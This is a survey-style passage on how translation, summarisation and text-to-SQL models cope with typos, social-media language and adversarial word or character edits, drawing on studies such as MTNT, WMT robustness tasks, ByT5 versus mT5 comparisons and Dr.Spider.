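Reducing q from 1% to 0.1% makes a random typo a tenth as likely to ruin a translation, but if edits were independent, an attacker who can try every replacement would still succeed on 92% of sentences. Real edits are not independent, and the harmful ones probably cluster in a few fragile sentences, so the true share of vulnerable sentences could be much lower. Tests with random noise don't measure that share, so how much lower it is remains unknown.

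Tolerance of random typos does force an attacker who guesses at random to make more attempts. If each guess succeeds with probability q, the attacker needs about 1/q attempts on average, so lowering q from 1% to 0.1% raises the average from 100 to 1,000. This helps if a service limits the number of requests, but much less if the attacker can use gradients from the model or a copy of it.

Existing experiments suggest that a model can tolerate natural spelling errors and still be vulnerable to adversarial ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues' model, trained on three kinds of noise, coped with natural errors but not with edits chosen by gradient. However, it was a small recurrent model trained on a narrow set of artificial errors. A large model trained on billions of sentences may have learned something more general. Attacks on pretrained systems such as mBART50 do not show whether this is the case,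 because they replaced whole words and often changed the meaning.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) studies random and adversarial noise in language models. It tests random noise on six models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, but its full analysis of adversarial noise inside the model uses only GPT-2, which is not a translation system.

Researchers could feasibly test this directly. They could take 200 sentences of about 100 letters that OPUS, M2M-100, several sizes of NLLB and a current language model all translate well, then have each model translate every version of each sentence with one letter replaced, leaving out replacements that create another real word. This comes to at most 500,000 translations per model, about a ninth of the number that Wallace and colleagues requested from each commercial service. The results would show each model's average loss and its exact worst case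 for a single replacement, which a weak attack might miss. People would then check whether the most damaging misspellings were still readable.

Two edits in the same sentence allow about three million combinations, so the researchers would have to search for the worst ones, using the same method and number of attempts for each model. If the worst-case loss fell along with the average from OPUS to the newest model, tests with random typos would be a reasonable guide to security. If only the average fell, researchers could infer little from a model's tolerance of typos about how well it withstands an attacker.

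## Does the improvement hold for text that people actually write?

Newer models translate real social media posts better than older models do, but the gap is much smaller than it is on text with random typos. Misspellings are only a small part of the difficulty, and people disagree about what a good translation of such posts looks like.

### More than typos

Michel and Neubig (2018), in *MTNT*, listed ways in which comments on the discussion site Reddit differ from the text that translation systems usually learn from:

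| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spelling | "recieve"; "could of" for "could have" |
| Grammar | "a tons of" |
| Missing words | "j'aime pas" for "je n'aime pas" (I don't like) |
| Spoken forms | "wanna"; "chais pas" for "je ne sais pas" (I don't know) |
| Slang abbreviations | "tbh" for "to be honest"; "mdr", the French "lol" |
| Mixed languages | "This is so kawaii" |
| Jargon | "upvote" |

Their list also includes dialect, emoji, odd capitals and swear words with some letters masked. Unlike typos, most of these forms are deliberate or reflect how the writer speaks. Learners' errors differ from both, because a learner who doesn't know the right verb form will probably repeat the mistake. Belinkov and Bisk's test, which inserted recorded misspellings into TED talks, covered little of this variety.

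Michel and Neubig wrote the sentence "#nlproc is actualy f*ing hARD tbh" and gave it to Google Translate in May 2018. The French output meant roughly that #nlproc was "in the process of" doing something obscene, followed by "hard hb".

### Reddit posts with professional translations

MTNT is a collection of English, French and Japanese Reddit comments with human translations. Michel and Neubig found noisy comments by comparing Reddit comments with a large body of clean text. They kept an English or French comment only if it contained a word that never occurred in the clean text. At least one line of the comment also had to be less probable than 99% of the clean sentences, according to a language model trained on the clean text.

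They then removed the most extreme comments and sent 15,000 of the rest in each language to professional translators. After checking the translations by hand, they kept about 1,000 sentence pairs for testing in each direction.

Even after this selection, a commercial checker found only 2.18 spelling errors per 100 English tokens. That is about ten times the rate in a standard news test, but far below the rates in most experiments with synthetic noise. Michel and Neubig trained recurrent subword models on parliamentary debates and news commentary, with these BLEU scores:

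| Test text | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| News | 33.5 | 28.9 |
| News discussions | 33.0 | 30.8 |
| MTNT | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| MTNT, after further training on Reddit posts | 29.7 | 30.3 |

Misspellings can't explain most of this drop. The formula that fitted Belinkov and Bisk's results predicts that misspelling 2.18% of the words would lower BLEU by about 5%, or less than two points, but the English-to-French model scored 11 points lower on MTNT than on news discussions. BLEU scores from different test sets aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

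Some of it comes from style. The models wrote "do not" where the human translators wrote "don't", and used the formal French "votre" (your) too often and the informal "tu" (you) too rarely. Such choices lower BLEU even when the meaning is right.

Other failures were real mistranslations of correctly spelled text. For example, "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?" uses colloquial grammar and means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?" The model's translation began "I do not know what is going on in the metro". After further training on Reddit posts, it began "I do not want to be in the metro".

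### Noise or an unfamiliar kind of text?

Rosales Núñez and colleagues give a better idea of how much the kind of text matters. They trained a French-to-English Transformer on formal text and another on television subtitles, using roughly the same number of words. These are the BLEU scores:

| Training text | Clean news | Subtitles | MTNT | Posts from Facebook, Twitter and a health forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
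| Formal text | 27.4 | 16.4 | 21.2 | 15.4 |
| Subtitles | 26.7 | 31.4 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

Training instead on subtitles, which are closer to conversation, raised the score by 7 points on MTNT and 12 on the other posts. The subtitle model scored at least as well on both sets of noisy posts as on clean news. For this model, an unfamiliar subject and style seem to have mattered about as much as the noise in social media text.

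The posts in the last set contain many usernames, links and names that stay the same in translation, so the French originals already score 15.1 BLEU against the English references. By that measure, the model trained on formal text did hardly better than leaving the posts in French.

Rosales Núñez and colleagues also labelled the unusual features in the best and worst translations from char2char and a Transformer. Names and inconsistent capitalization caused the most trouble. Char2char's character-level input did not help overall, and the model scored below the Transformer on MTNT with either training set.

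### Cleaning the human translations

MTNT's translators often kept the noise in their translations. One English reference reads "REEEEEEE bored of the normies on my eiffel", so a system that translated the French original into ordinary English would get a lower score.

Bolding, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Ask Language Model to Clean Your Noisy Translation Data*, used GPT-3.5 to produce cleaner references and called the result C-MTNT. They tried three methods: cleaning the existing translation with the source as a guide, cleaning it without the source, and translating the source from scratch. If an automatic score suggested that the meaning had changed too much, they repeated the request, up to ten times.

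With the first method, spelling and grammar errors in the French references fell from 7.1 to 0.6 per 100 tokens, and profanities from 5.5 to 0.5. The English references improved less, and the Japanese ones hardly changed. Four of the researchers compared the methods on 100 sentences without knowing which was which. They preferred cleaning with the source in 30% of comparisons, cleaning without it in 23%, and neither in the rest.

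C-MTNT is a better test than MTNT for a system meant to turn messy text into standard text. But its sources are the same Reddit posts as MTNT's, so its scores still don't separate the effect of noise from the effect of subject matter. Its references are in GPT-3.5's wording, which may also favour systems that write like GPT-3.5.

### Two competitions

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, held competitions for robust systems in 2019 and 2020. Eleven teams took part in the first, which used new Reddit comments collected in the same way as MTNT (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019, *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*). The system from Naver Labs had the highest BLEU score in all four translation directions. For English to French it scored 41.4, compared with 22.1 for the organisers' baseline.

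Naver's team removed faulty sentence pairs from the training data, which added more than five BLEU points and greatly reduced hallucinations. They also replaced emoji with a placeholder, converted text to lower case with separate markers for capitals, and added misspelled copies of training sentences. They did not report how much each robustness method contributed.

Results from Charles University in Prague suggest that much of the progress came from a stronger general model. The university's Transformer scored more than 10 points above the baseline before any training on MTNT. Further training on MTNT added about 2 points, compared with about 8 for the weaker baseline models.

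Professional translators rated the outputs from 1 to 100, and their ratings mostly agreed with BLEU. The exception was English to Japanese, where they rated the system from NTT, a Japanese company, above Naver's (66.5 to 63.9) even though NTT's had a lower BLEU score. NTT's system used more colloquial expressions, which suited the posts better.

Specia, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, report a harder test. Teams first had to translate without knowing what kinds of text to expect. Three raters scored each translation from 1 to 5 and flagged "catastrophic" errors, such as a wrong name, a reversed negation or an added insult:

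| Test text | Systems' outputs with a catastrophic error | Human translations with one |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors' comments | 49–76% | 23% |
| Reddit comments | 36–51% | 16–18% |
| German sentences from a speech collection | 6–15% | 4% |

The organisers had chosen Wikipedia comments likely to cause serious errors, including many with toxic language. The raters may also have been too strict, since they found catastrophic errors in nearly a quarter of the professional translations. Specia and colleagues suspect that raters sometimes flagged an insult that was already in the source. The comparison with human translators is therefore more informative than the percentages. On Reddit comments, even the best systems had at least twice as many flagged translations as the humans.

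BLEU was a poor measure of translation quality this time. One online service tied for the highest BLEU score on Japanese-to-English Reddit comments but came last in the human ratings.

Few teams in the competition used methods designed for noisy text, and those that added noise to their training data saw no clear benefit. Training on examples of the kind of text being translated helped more. After Naver's team trained on a small set of translated Reddit comments, the share of its English-to-Japanese outputs with a catastrophic error fell from 49% to 36%.

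### Newer models on Reddit posts

Peters and Martins tested the models from their typo experiments on MTNT. These are the COMET scores, with the clean FLORES sentences for comparison:

| Model | Clean text, English to French | MTNT, English to French | MTNT, French to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| OPUS, trained further on MTNT | – | 79.4 | 81.7 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
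| NLLB, trained further on MTNT | – | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 88.8 | 80.7 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 81.3 | 84.7 |

The models rank in the same order as on clean text, but GPT-3.5's lead over OPUS in English to French grows from 1.1 points to 3.8. Based on the models' COMET-slopes, misspellings in 2.18% of the words should add only 1.0 to 1.5 points to the gap. The slopes are unreliable for such light noise, but the larger increase suggests that GPT-3.5 is also better at slang, informal grammar or the subjects people discuss on Reddit.

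After a little training on Reddit posts, OPUS outperformed the ordinary version of the much larger NLLB. A developer who knows what kind of text to expect can therefore gain as much from training on suitable examples as from using a larger model.

### Tweets with corrected copies

To isolate the effect of noise, Peters and Martins used MultiLexNorm, which pairs social media posts, mostly tweets, with versions that people have corrected word by word. Between 7% and 9% of the words in the English, German and Spanish posts needed correcting. The collection has no human translations, so Peters and Martins used COMETKiwi, a metric related to COMET that scores a translation without a reference.

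Let x_c be the corrected post, y_c the model's translation of it, and y_n the model's translation of the original, noisy post. The quality difference is

ΔQE = QE(x_c, y_c) − QE(x_c, y_n)

QE is the COMETKiwi score. If the two translations score 84 and 80, ΔQE is 4. Both scores use the corrected post as the source, so misspellings in the source can't make the metric less accurate. A value near zero means that the noise did little harm.

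| Model | English to German | English to Spanish | German to English | Spanish to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| NLLB | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| TowerInstruct | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

This is the best evidence that the improvement extends to natural noise, since each model translated the same posts with and without the noise. The models rank in the same order in every translation direction. However, OPUS lost only about six times as much as GPT-3.5 from English to German, compared with 19 times as much under random letter swaps. NLLB was barely more robust than OPUS when translating from Spanish.

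These figures are less certain because there are no reference translations. A model that mistranslates both versions equally badly gets a ΔQE of zero, and COMETKiwi may miss an error that reads fluently. It may also penalise a translation for being as informal as the original tweet.

Comparing the two translations directly doesn't solve this problem, because similar changes in wording can do different amounts of harm. From German to English, the BLEU score of y_n against y_c was between 74.6 and 75.8 for OPUS, NLLB and TowerInstruct, but their quality differences ranged from 4.0 to 2.2.

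### Test sets with all three parts

Ideally, a test would include the original post, a corrected copy and a human translation. Peters and Martins knew of no such collection, but at least two earlier projects had included all three. *PheMT* (2020), a Japanese-to-English test set, tests one feature at a time by comparing the original sentence with a version in which only that feature is normalised. Normalising abbreviated nouns changed the BLEU scores of five systems by between −0.2 and +0.7, so these abbreviations did little measurable harm.

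For *RoCS-MT*, Bawden and Sagot (2023) chose Reddit comments with especially non-standard English, normalised them by hand and had professionals translate the normalised versions into five languages. The translations are therefore mostly in standard language too.

WMT's main competition now also includes informal and spoken material. In the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) call for an end to "easy test sets". According to WMT (2025), teams received automatic speech transcripts with the video, and social media posts with a screenshot. This is closer to how people encounter such text, and the video or screenshot could help a system resolve a transcription error. But a ranking on these texts alone can't measure how much quality a system lost to noise.

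### Should a translation keep the writer's style?

Correcting a misspelling like "recieve" loses nothing, but turning "gooooaaal" into "goal" loses some of the excitement. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared the rules used to translate four collections of posts. Three of them are FooTweets, which contains tweets about the 2014 football World Cup; MMTC, which contains French tweets; and PFSMB, the set of French posts that Rosales Núñez and colleagues used.

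| Feature | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched words ("gooooaaal") | Standardise | Use an equivalent | Use an equivalent | Use an equivalent |
| Informal abbreviations ("gonna") | Standardise | Standardise | Standardise | Use an equivalent |
| Acronyms ("tbh") | Spell out if natural | Spell out if natural | Use an equivalent | Use an equivalent |
| Unusual punctuation | Standardise | Copy | Copy | Copy |

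All four sets of rules require translators to correct spelling and grammar, copy emoji and translate open swearing with equivalent swearing. They differ mainly on forms that writers choose deliberately. How to treat these forms depends partly on what the translation is for. FooTweets was built to study the feelings that tweets express, so there was good reason to keep the tone.

An apparent weakness in a model can therefore be a difference in convention. NLLB outscored Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by several COMET points on MMTC, where many tweets start with a list of usernames. NLLB mostly kept the usernames, while Gemma left them out. When Nishimwe and colleagues told Gemma how to treat such features, its score rose by up to 9 points and matched NLLB's. On RoCS-MT, the corresponding instructions added only 0.2 points because Gemma already wrote fairly standard French.

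In a 2026 version of the study, Nishimwe and colleagues tested six language models and again found that scores improved when the instructions matched the collection's rules.

Gemma also tended to soften swearing. One French writer used a vulgar expression to describe waking up, and Gemma translated it as "a rough awakening". That may suit a reader who only wants the facts, but a moderator deciding whether a post is abusive needs to know how strong the original was. When instructed to keep profanity, Gemma used a cruder phrase, but the COMET score barely reflected the change in tone, rising only from 72.7 to 73.0.

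Nishimwe and colleagues object to the assumption behind C-MTNT that a good translation of noisy text is always clean. The cleaned French references contain less than a tenth as much profanity as the originals, so a system that translates swearing faithfully may lose points for it.

Keeping the style can also introduce errors. Gemma translated "mtn", short for "maintenant" (now), as "rn now", which repeats "now". The instructions for stretched and misspelled words can also conflict, since a stretched word is misspelled too. Gemma was told to carry over the stretching in "niceeee" but wrote the ordinary German word "nett".

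Instructions about style did not help when Gemma got the meaning of a word wrong. One French post began "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila", where "stoplé" is a phonetic spelling of "s'il te plaît" (please). Gemma's translation began "Thomas stopped" both with and without the instructions.

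## Are T5-style models robust on tasks other than translation?

Google's T5 can perform many tasks besides translation, and a few words at the start of the input specify the task. Its output might be a label such as "positive", a one-sentence summary of an article or a database query. According to *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), earlier models chose labels with a separate output layer, whereas T5 writes the label as text. The same paper notes that encoder-decoder models are now largely confined to the T5 family because developers prefer decoder-only language models. Much of the evidence about noise therefore comes from models far smaller than today's leading systems.

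### Does filling in blanks prepare a model for typos?

T5 is pretrained by filling in blanks. In "The doctor examined the patient and prescribed antibiotics", a program might replace "examined the" and "antibiotics" with numbered markers. The model then writes each marker followed by the missing words. In mT5, the blanks average three tokens.

This could help with damaged text. To fill a blank, the model has to infer from context what the writer probably wrote, much as a person does when reading "the doctro examined the patient".

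But a marker shows exactly where the damage is, whereas the model must detect a typo on its own. A blank also only removes information, while the pieces of a misspelled word can suggest the wrong meaning, as when "taile" splits into "tail" and "e".

The evidence is indirect. mT5 became a good spelling corrector after Peters and Martins trained it on misspelled text, but the skill may have come from that training. *KeySense* (2026), a study of touchscreen typing, found that Flan-T5 (T5 further trained to follow instructions) restored mistyped words better than decoder-only models with seven or eight billion parameters. This was partly because the larger models often wrote more than the one word requested. A more direct test would pretrain two copies of a network on the same text, one by filling in blanks and the other by predicting the next word, then compare them on misspelled input.

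Training a model to fill in blanks is not enough by itself to make it robust. mT5 and its sister model ByT5 were both trained this way, but mT5 was much more fragile in their developers' tests.

### Bytes against subwords

Xue and colleagues compared the two models, each with 1.23 billion parameters, on two tasks. In XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In TyDiQA, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. The researchers damaged the text in five ways:

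- They deleted each character with a probability of 10%.
- They repeated each character one to three times with a probability of 20%.
- They capitalised every letter and put spaces between them, so "an owl" became "A N O W L".
- They capitalised every letter without adding spaces.
- They made each letter upper or lower case at random.

The table shows the points each model lost, with mT5 first and ByT5 second. On clean text, mT5 scored 81.1 on XNLI and 85.3 on TyDiQA, and ByT5 scored 79.7 and 87.7.

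| Noise | XNLI, noise in training too | TyDiQA, noise in training too | XNLI, noise only in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted characters | 10.2 / 8.2 | 24.0 / 19.5 | 18.3 / 11.4 |
| Repeated characters | 8.5 / 4.1 | 9.5 / 3.0 | 12.3 / 5.9 |
| Spaced capitals | 32.0 / 8.7 | 27.7 / 4.8 | 34.4 / 24.4 |
| Capitals | 7.0 / 1.5 | 8.0 / 0.5 | 8.1 / 1.7 |
| Random capitals | 25.7 / 1.5 | 14.3 / 0.2 | 19.2 / 5.9 |

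ByT5 lost less in every case. Its advantage was greatest with random capitals, probably because each letter has only two forms to learn, while a subword tokenizer can split a randomly capitalised word in many ways. When the noise was also in the training text, the advantage was smallest with deletions. They remove information that no choice of tokens can restore, and a six-letter word has a 47% chance of losing at least one letter.

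TyDiQA is the harder test for a generative model. The researchers corrupted the question and the passage but left the reference answer clean, so the model often had to find a misspelled answer and spell it correctly.

ByT5 and mT5 differ in more than their tokens. ByT5 has 36 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, while mT5 has 24 of each. ByT5 was also pretrained on about a quarter as much text, with longer blanks to fill in. When Xue and colleagues gave mT5 the same 36–12 split, its scores on clean text rose slightly, so some of ByT5's robustness could come from its deeper encoder.

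*MANTa* (2022) also compared T5 and ByT5, with 5% to 15% of the bytes deleted, replaced or inserted. The models performed similarly when the noise appeared only in the test. When it appeared in training too, ByT5 adapted and T5's performance quickly fell. Both papers found that ByT5 learned to handle noise better than T5, but their results differ on whether it has an advantage on noise that was absent from training.

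Larger subword models can also nearly match byte-level models on informal text. On questions about tweets, the smallest ByT5 outscored the smallest mT5 by 65.7 to 54.4, but the largest ByT5 led the largest mT5 by only 72.0 to 70.8. The test has no clean version of the tweets, and the smallest ByT5 was also far better at answering questions about ordinary passages, so the gap between the smallest models may have little to do with noise. Reading bytes is also slow, and ByT5 took 3.7 to 6.4 times as long as mT5 to summarise news articles.

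### Wikipedia typos and model size

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, compared five sizes of mT5 on misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. The models performed XNLI and sorted requests to a voice assistant into seven types, in six languages. They also labelled the names of people, places and organisations in five of those languages. Misspelled names are rare in the edit history, so the researchers used a program that imitates keyboard typos for that task. The table shows the percentage points lost:

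| Parameters | XNLI, clean score | XNLI, loss | Requests, loss | Names, loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 69.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 580 million | 79.5 | 5.9 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 billion | 83.8 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 3.7 billion | 86.0 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 13 billion | 87.3 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The paper describes the smallest model as the most vulnerable, but its average loss was the second lowest. This is partly because its score had less room to fall. Random guessing on XNLI scores about 33, and the smallest model was only 36 points above that on clean text. As a share of the points above chance, the five XNLI losses, from the smallest model to the largest, are 12.5%, 12.7%, 10.9%, 9.8% and 8.1%. By this measure, larger models were more robust from 1.2 billion parameters upwards.

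This is fairly good evidence for an effect of model size, because the five models had the same design and pretraining corpus. However, their fine-tuning on XNLI differed. The three smaller models made six passes through the training examples, while the two larger ones made two passes with a learning rate one-tenth as high.

The results on names are less informative. mT5 scored only 38 to 53 on clean text, compared with 90 for mBERT, an older model with 179 million parameters. The largest mT5 lost 1.9 of its 45.2 points and mBERT lost 3.9 of its 90.2, which is about 4% in both cases. mT5's small loss in points therefore doesn't show that it was more robust than mBERT on this task.

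Some of the XNLI losses may reflect problems with the noisy test data rather than with the models. For *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022), Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues had language experts check similar noise. The experts considered more than 5% noise unrealistic for XNLI and found that heavy noise sometimes changed the correct label. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues altered 9% to 15% of the XNLI tokens.

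Comparisons between model families are even harder to interpret. The decoder-only models BLOOM and Falcon, each with seven billion parameters, lost 4.3 and 3.7 points on average, more than even the smallest mT5. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that mT5 benefited from more training data and that decoder-only models are weaker at labelling names. But in *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of event detection in Bangla, the decoder-only model did better under noise. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters lost 2.7 points from a clean score of 57.6, while the encoder-only BanglaBERT lost 14.6 from 68.9.

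These families differ in size, data and training as well as architecture, so neither result shows which architecture is more robust. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes a way to turn an existing decoder-only model into an encoder-decoder one, starting from its parameters. Comparing the original and converted models on misspelled text would be a fairer test.

All three of mT5's tasks require the model to output labels, so they provide limited evidence about generation. If a typo makes the model misread the name of an album in "I want to hear the album", the model can still label the request correctly, but a translation or summary would probably contain the mistake.

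### Questions about edited passages

Real edits are often larger than typos. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced Wikipedia passages in question-answering tests with versions from the articles' edit histories. They kept only questions whose answer still appeared in the new passage. Many edits corrected the language or added detail, so the new text was often better written.

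Most edits did little harm. The 16 encoder-only models they tested first lost at most about 3%, even on the worst-affected group of questions. The researchers then selected passages that had caused errors in those models and gave them to four sizes of Flan-T5. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. The table shows the relative fall in F1 on two sets, the second of which also contains questions with no answer in the passage:

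| Flan-T5 parameters | First set, clean F1 | First set, loss | Second set, clean F1 | Second set, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 64.8 | 14.3% | 44.6 | 6.2% |
| 250 million | 85.0 | 13.6% | 72.9 | 13.8% |
| 780 million | 92.5 | 11.1% | 81.0 | 11.0% |
| 3 billion | 91.6 | 11.1% | 85.8 | 12.8% |

Increasing the model size from 80 million to 780 million parameters helped on the first set, but increasing it to 3 billion didn't help further. On the second set, the smallest model appears the most robust, probably because it got most of the questions wrong anyway.

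The losses are much higher than they would be on ordinary Wikipedia text, because the test consists of passages that had already misled other models. Human annotators could still find the answer in 86% of a sample of such cases. Wu and colleagues also found that an edit was more likely to cause an error when it changed the sentence containing the answer, and that the amount of text changed had little effect.

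### Summaries of cluttered documents

A program that copies an article from a web page may also copy advertisements, links and code. In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested whether such extra text makes summaries worse. They used PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model that Google pretrained for summarisation, and inserted lines of code, emoji, web addresses or unrelated sentences between the sentences of a document.

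They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both summaries contain in the same order. The table shows the points lost, using the geometric mean of the three scores, when half of the input was noise:

| Documents | Inserted text | 50 million parameters | 200 million | 500 million |
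|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news) | Code | 10.2 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| XSum (news) | Unrelated sentences | 9.4 | 8.9 | 5.5 |
| SAMSum (chats) | Code | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| SAMSum (chats) | Unrelated sentences | 9.9 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Reddit posts | Code | 4.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Reddit posts | Unrelated sentences | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Larger models were much more robust on news with inserted code, where the largest lost only 1.3 points from a clean score of 37.2. Size hardly helped on chats with unrelated sentences, and on Reddit posts the larger models lost more than the smaller ones. This may be because code is easy to recognise as out of place, whereas a stray sentence could be part of the conversation. The three models share a design, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of size than comparing models from different families would, but each setting had only one random set of insertions.

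Some summaries failed completely, which the average loss doesn't show. When the news articles contained code, the middle-sized model produced only a full stop in 145 cases, compared with one case on clean text. In another 62 cases it produced "All images are copyrighted.", which was the reference summary of 39 articles in the training data. The model had apparently stopped summarising and repeated a common training sentence, much as Raunak and colleagues' translation models copied false translations after training on mismatched pairs.

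Noise can harm a summary by changing the encoder's vectors for the clean text or by drawing the decoder's attention to the noise itself. To separate these effects, Krishna and colleagues let the encoder process the whole input but deleted the noise's vectors before decoding. This recovered part of the loss on XSum news articles and on chats, so both effects contributed there. It did not help on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and it made summaries of Reddit posts worse when the noise was web addresses or unrelated sentences.

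They also built a filter that needs no examples of noise. It averages the encoder's vectors for each sentence into one vector z and computes

score = M_task(z) − M_web(z), where M(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

M is a squared distance from the average vector μ, adjusted by Σ for how widely the vectors normally vary. The filter scores a sentence as its distance from the summariser's training documents minus its distance from general web text. Suppose z were a single number, with mean 2 and variance 1 in the training documents, and mean 5 and variance 9 on the web. A sentence at 2 would score 0 − 1 = −1, and one at 6 would score 16 − 0.1 = 15.9. The filter removes sentences that score higher than 99% of those in clean documents.

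Filtering raised the largest model's score from 31.9 to 38.6 on chats with unrelated sentences, compared with 41.6 on clean text. But it lowered the smallest model's score from 25.3 to 23.4 on CNN and Daily Mail articles with code, because removing useful sentences can do more harm than leaving the noise in.

### Changing one word of a news report

Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, attacked newer summarisers than Seq2Sick had, including BART. Their attack finds the input word that receives the most attention from the decoder, ignoring names of people and places. BART generates ten replacements for that word, and the attack uses gradients to pick the one most likely to lower the probability of the correct summary.

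The attack changed one word in each text from Gigaword, a collection of short news items. This lowered the ROUGE-1 score of SSTIA, a summariser that had already received extra training on altered text, by 4.0 points to 36.6. Another summariser lost an average of 7.3 points across the ROUGE scores on longer articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but there the attack changed 5% of the tokens, or about 35 words per article.

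Their examples show very different kinds of damage:

| Change in the source | Change in the summary |
|---|---|
| conference → confecence | The meeting is now in Greece, which the source doesn't mention |
| government → party | Obama now supports the economic policies of the "gop", the opposing party |
| wildfire → bonfire | The fire is now a bonfire, and the ski resort is now in California |
| spokesman → spokesperson | "Philippine president" becomes "ramos", the president's name |

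The first two are serious errors. In the third, "bonfire" is faithful to the altered source, but California is wrong because the fire was in Idaho. The fourth summary is as good as the original but probably matches the reference less closely. ROUGE therefore overstates how often the attack caused a real error, and it does not distinguish a harmless name change from a report that Obama supports the opposing party.

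In 50 cases where the summary got worse, the replacement words were on average only a quarter as common as the originals. "Party" occurred with "gop" six times as often as "government" did. This suggests that the summariser was partly following word associations instead of the sentence's meaning. Chen and colleagues did not compare different sizes of BART, so their results don't show whether a larger version would resist the attack.

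BART was pretrained to repair damaged text, but one misspelled word still caused it to output a made-up location. The pretraining may still help, but it doesn't fully protect the model from noisy input.

### Database queries as an exact test

Errors are easier to identify in text-to-SQL than in tasks evaluated with scores like ROUGE, which do not reliably distinguish a harmless change from a serious error. A text-to-SQL model takes a question and a description of a database and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. A program runs the query and compares the result with that of a correct query. A wrong query occasionally returns the right result by chance, but nobody has to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing.

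*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 17 tests of this kind, with about 15,000 altered examples. Three change the database, for instance by renaming "country" to "nation" or storing birth years instead of ages. Nine reword the question, and five change its meaning slightly so that it requires a different query.

It is hard to reword a question without changing its meaning. The researchers first asked people to reword 100 questions, and only 270 of the 500 rewordings kept exactly the same meaning. They then used a language model to write more rewordings, and people with SQL expertise checked the results.

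The table gives the percentage of correct queries before and after each kind of change. T5-Base and T5-Large have roughly 250 and 780 million parameters. Picard is T5-3B plus a component that links words in the question to values in the database and another that stops the decoder from writing invalid SQL.

| Change | T5-Base | T5-Large | T5-3B | Picard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database altered | 51.1 → 22.8 | 64.0 → 36.7 | 69.5 → 42.9 | 78.9 → 55.0 |
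| Question reworded | 53.9 → 40.3 | 63.6 → 50.9 | 68.2 → 54.9 | 76.0 → 65.0 |
| Meaning changed slightly | 56.9 → 51.8 | 65.5 → 64.7 | 70.9 → 69.5 | 76.3 → 74.0 |
| Average of all 17 tests | 54.3 → 40.6 | 64.2 → 52.4 | 69.2 → 57.1 | 76.6 → 65.9 |
| Relative robustness | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 83.0 |

Relative robustness is the percentage of originally correct answers that stay correct:

relative robustness = 100 × (questions right both before and after) / (questions right before)

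Relative robustness can reveal failures that don't show up in average scores. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly at first, then gets 15 of those wrong and 5 new ones right, its accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. Its relative robustness, the share of originally correct answers that stay correct, is 55/70, or 79%.

Larger T5 models were more robust, but most of the gain came between Base and Large. Going from Large to 3B roughly quadrupled the number of parameters and added 2.1 points of relative robustness. Picard's two additions raised it by another 4.5 points with the same underlying model.

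Changing how a database stores its information lowered accuracy the most. On changes of this kind, Picard's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 43.7%. In one example, the new database held birth years instead of ages, but when asked about the youngest singer, Picard still sorted by the age column, which no longer existed. To answer correctly, the model had to work out that the youngest person has the latest birth year, an inference that handling a typo doesn't require.

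The small changes in meaning test whether a model responds to a detail that should change its output. Picard generated a correct query for the "3 youngest winners", but when the number became 8, its query selected winners aged 8.

Chang and colleagues also tested Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on computer code. Unlike Picard, Codex received a few instructions and examples in its prompt and no special training for the task. Its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 60.7% when the database changed, a smaller drop than Picard's, and from 75.3% to 60.8% when the question changed, a larger drop than Picard's. Abbreviated column names lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with 10.2 for Picard.

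Chang and colleagues suggest that Codex had seen many abbreviated names in public code. That fits its results better than size does, since size alone would not explain why Codex was more robust to one kind of change and less robust to another. But OpenAI had not fully published Codex's details, and the researchers call their explanation subjective.

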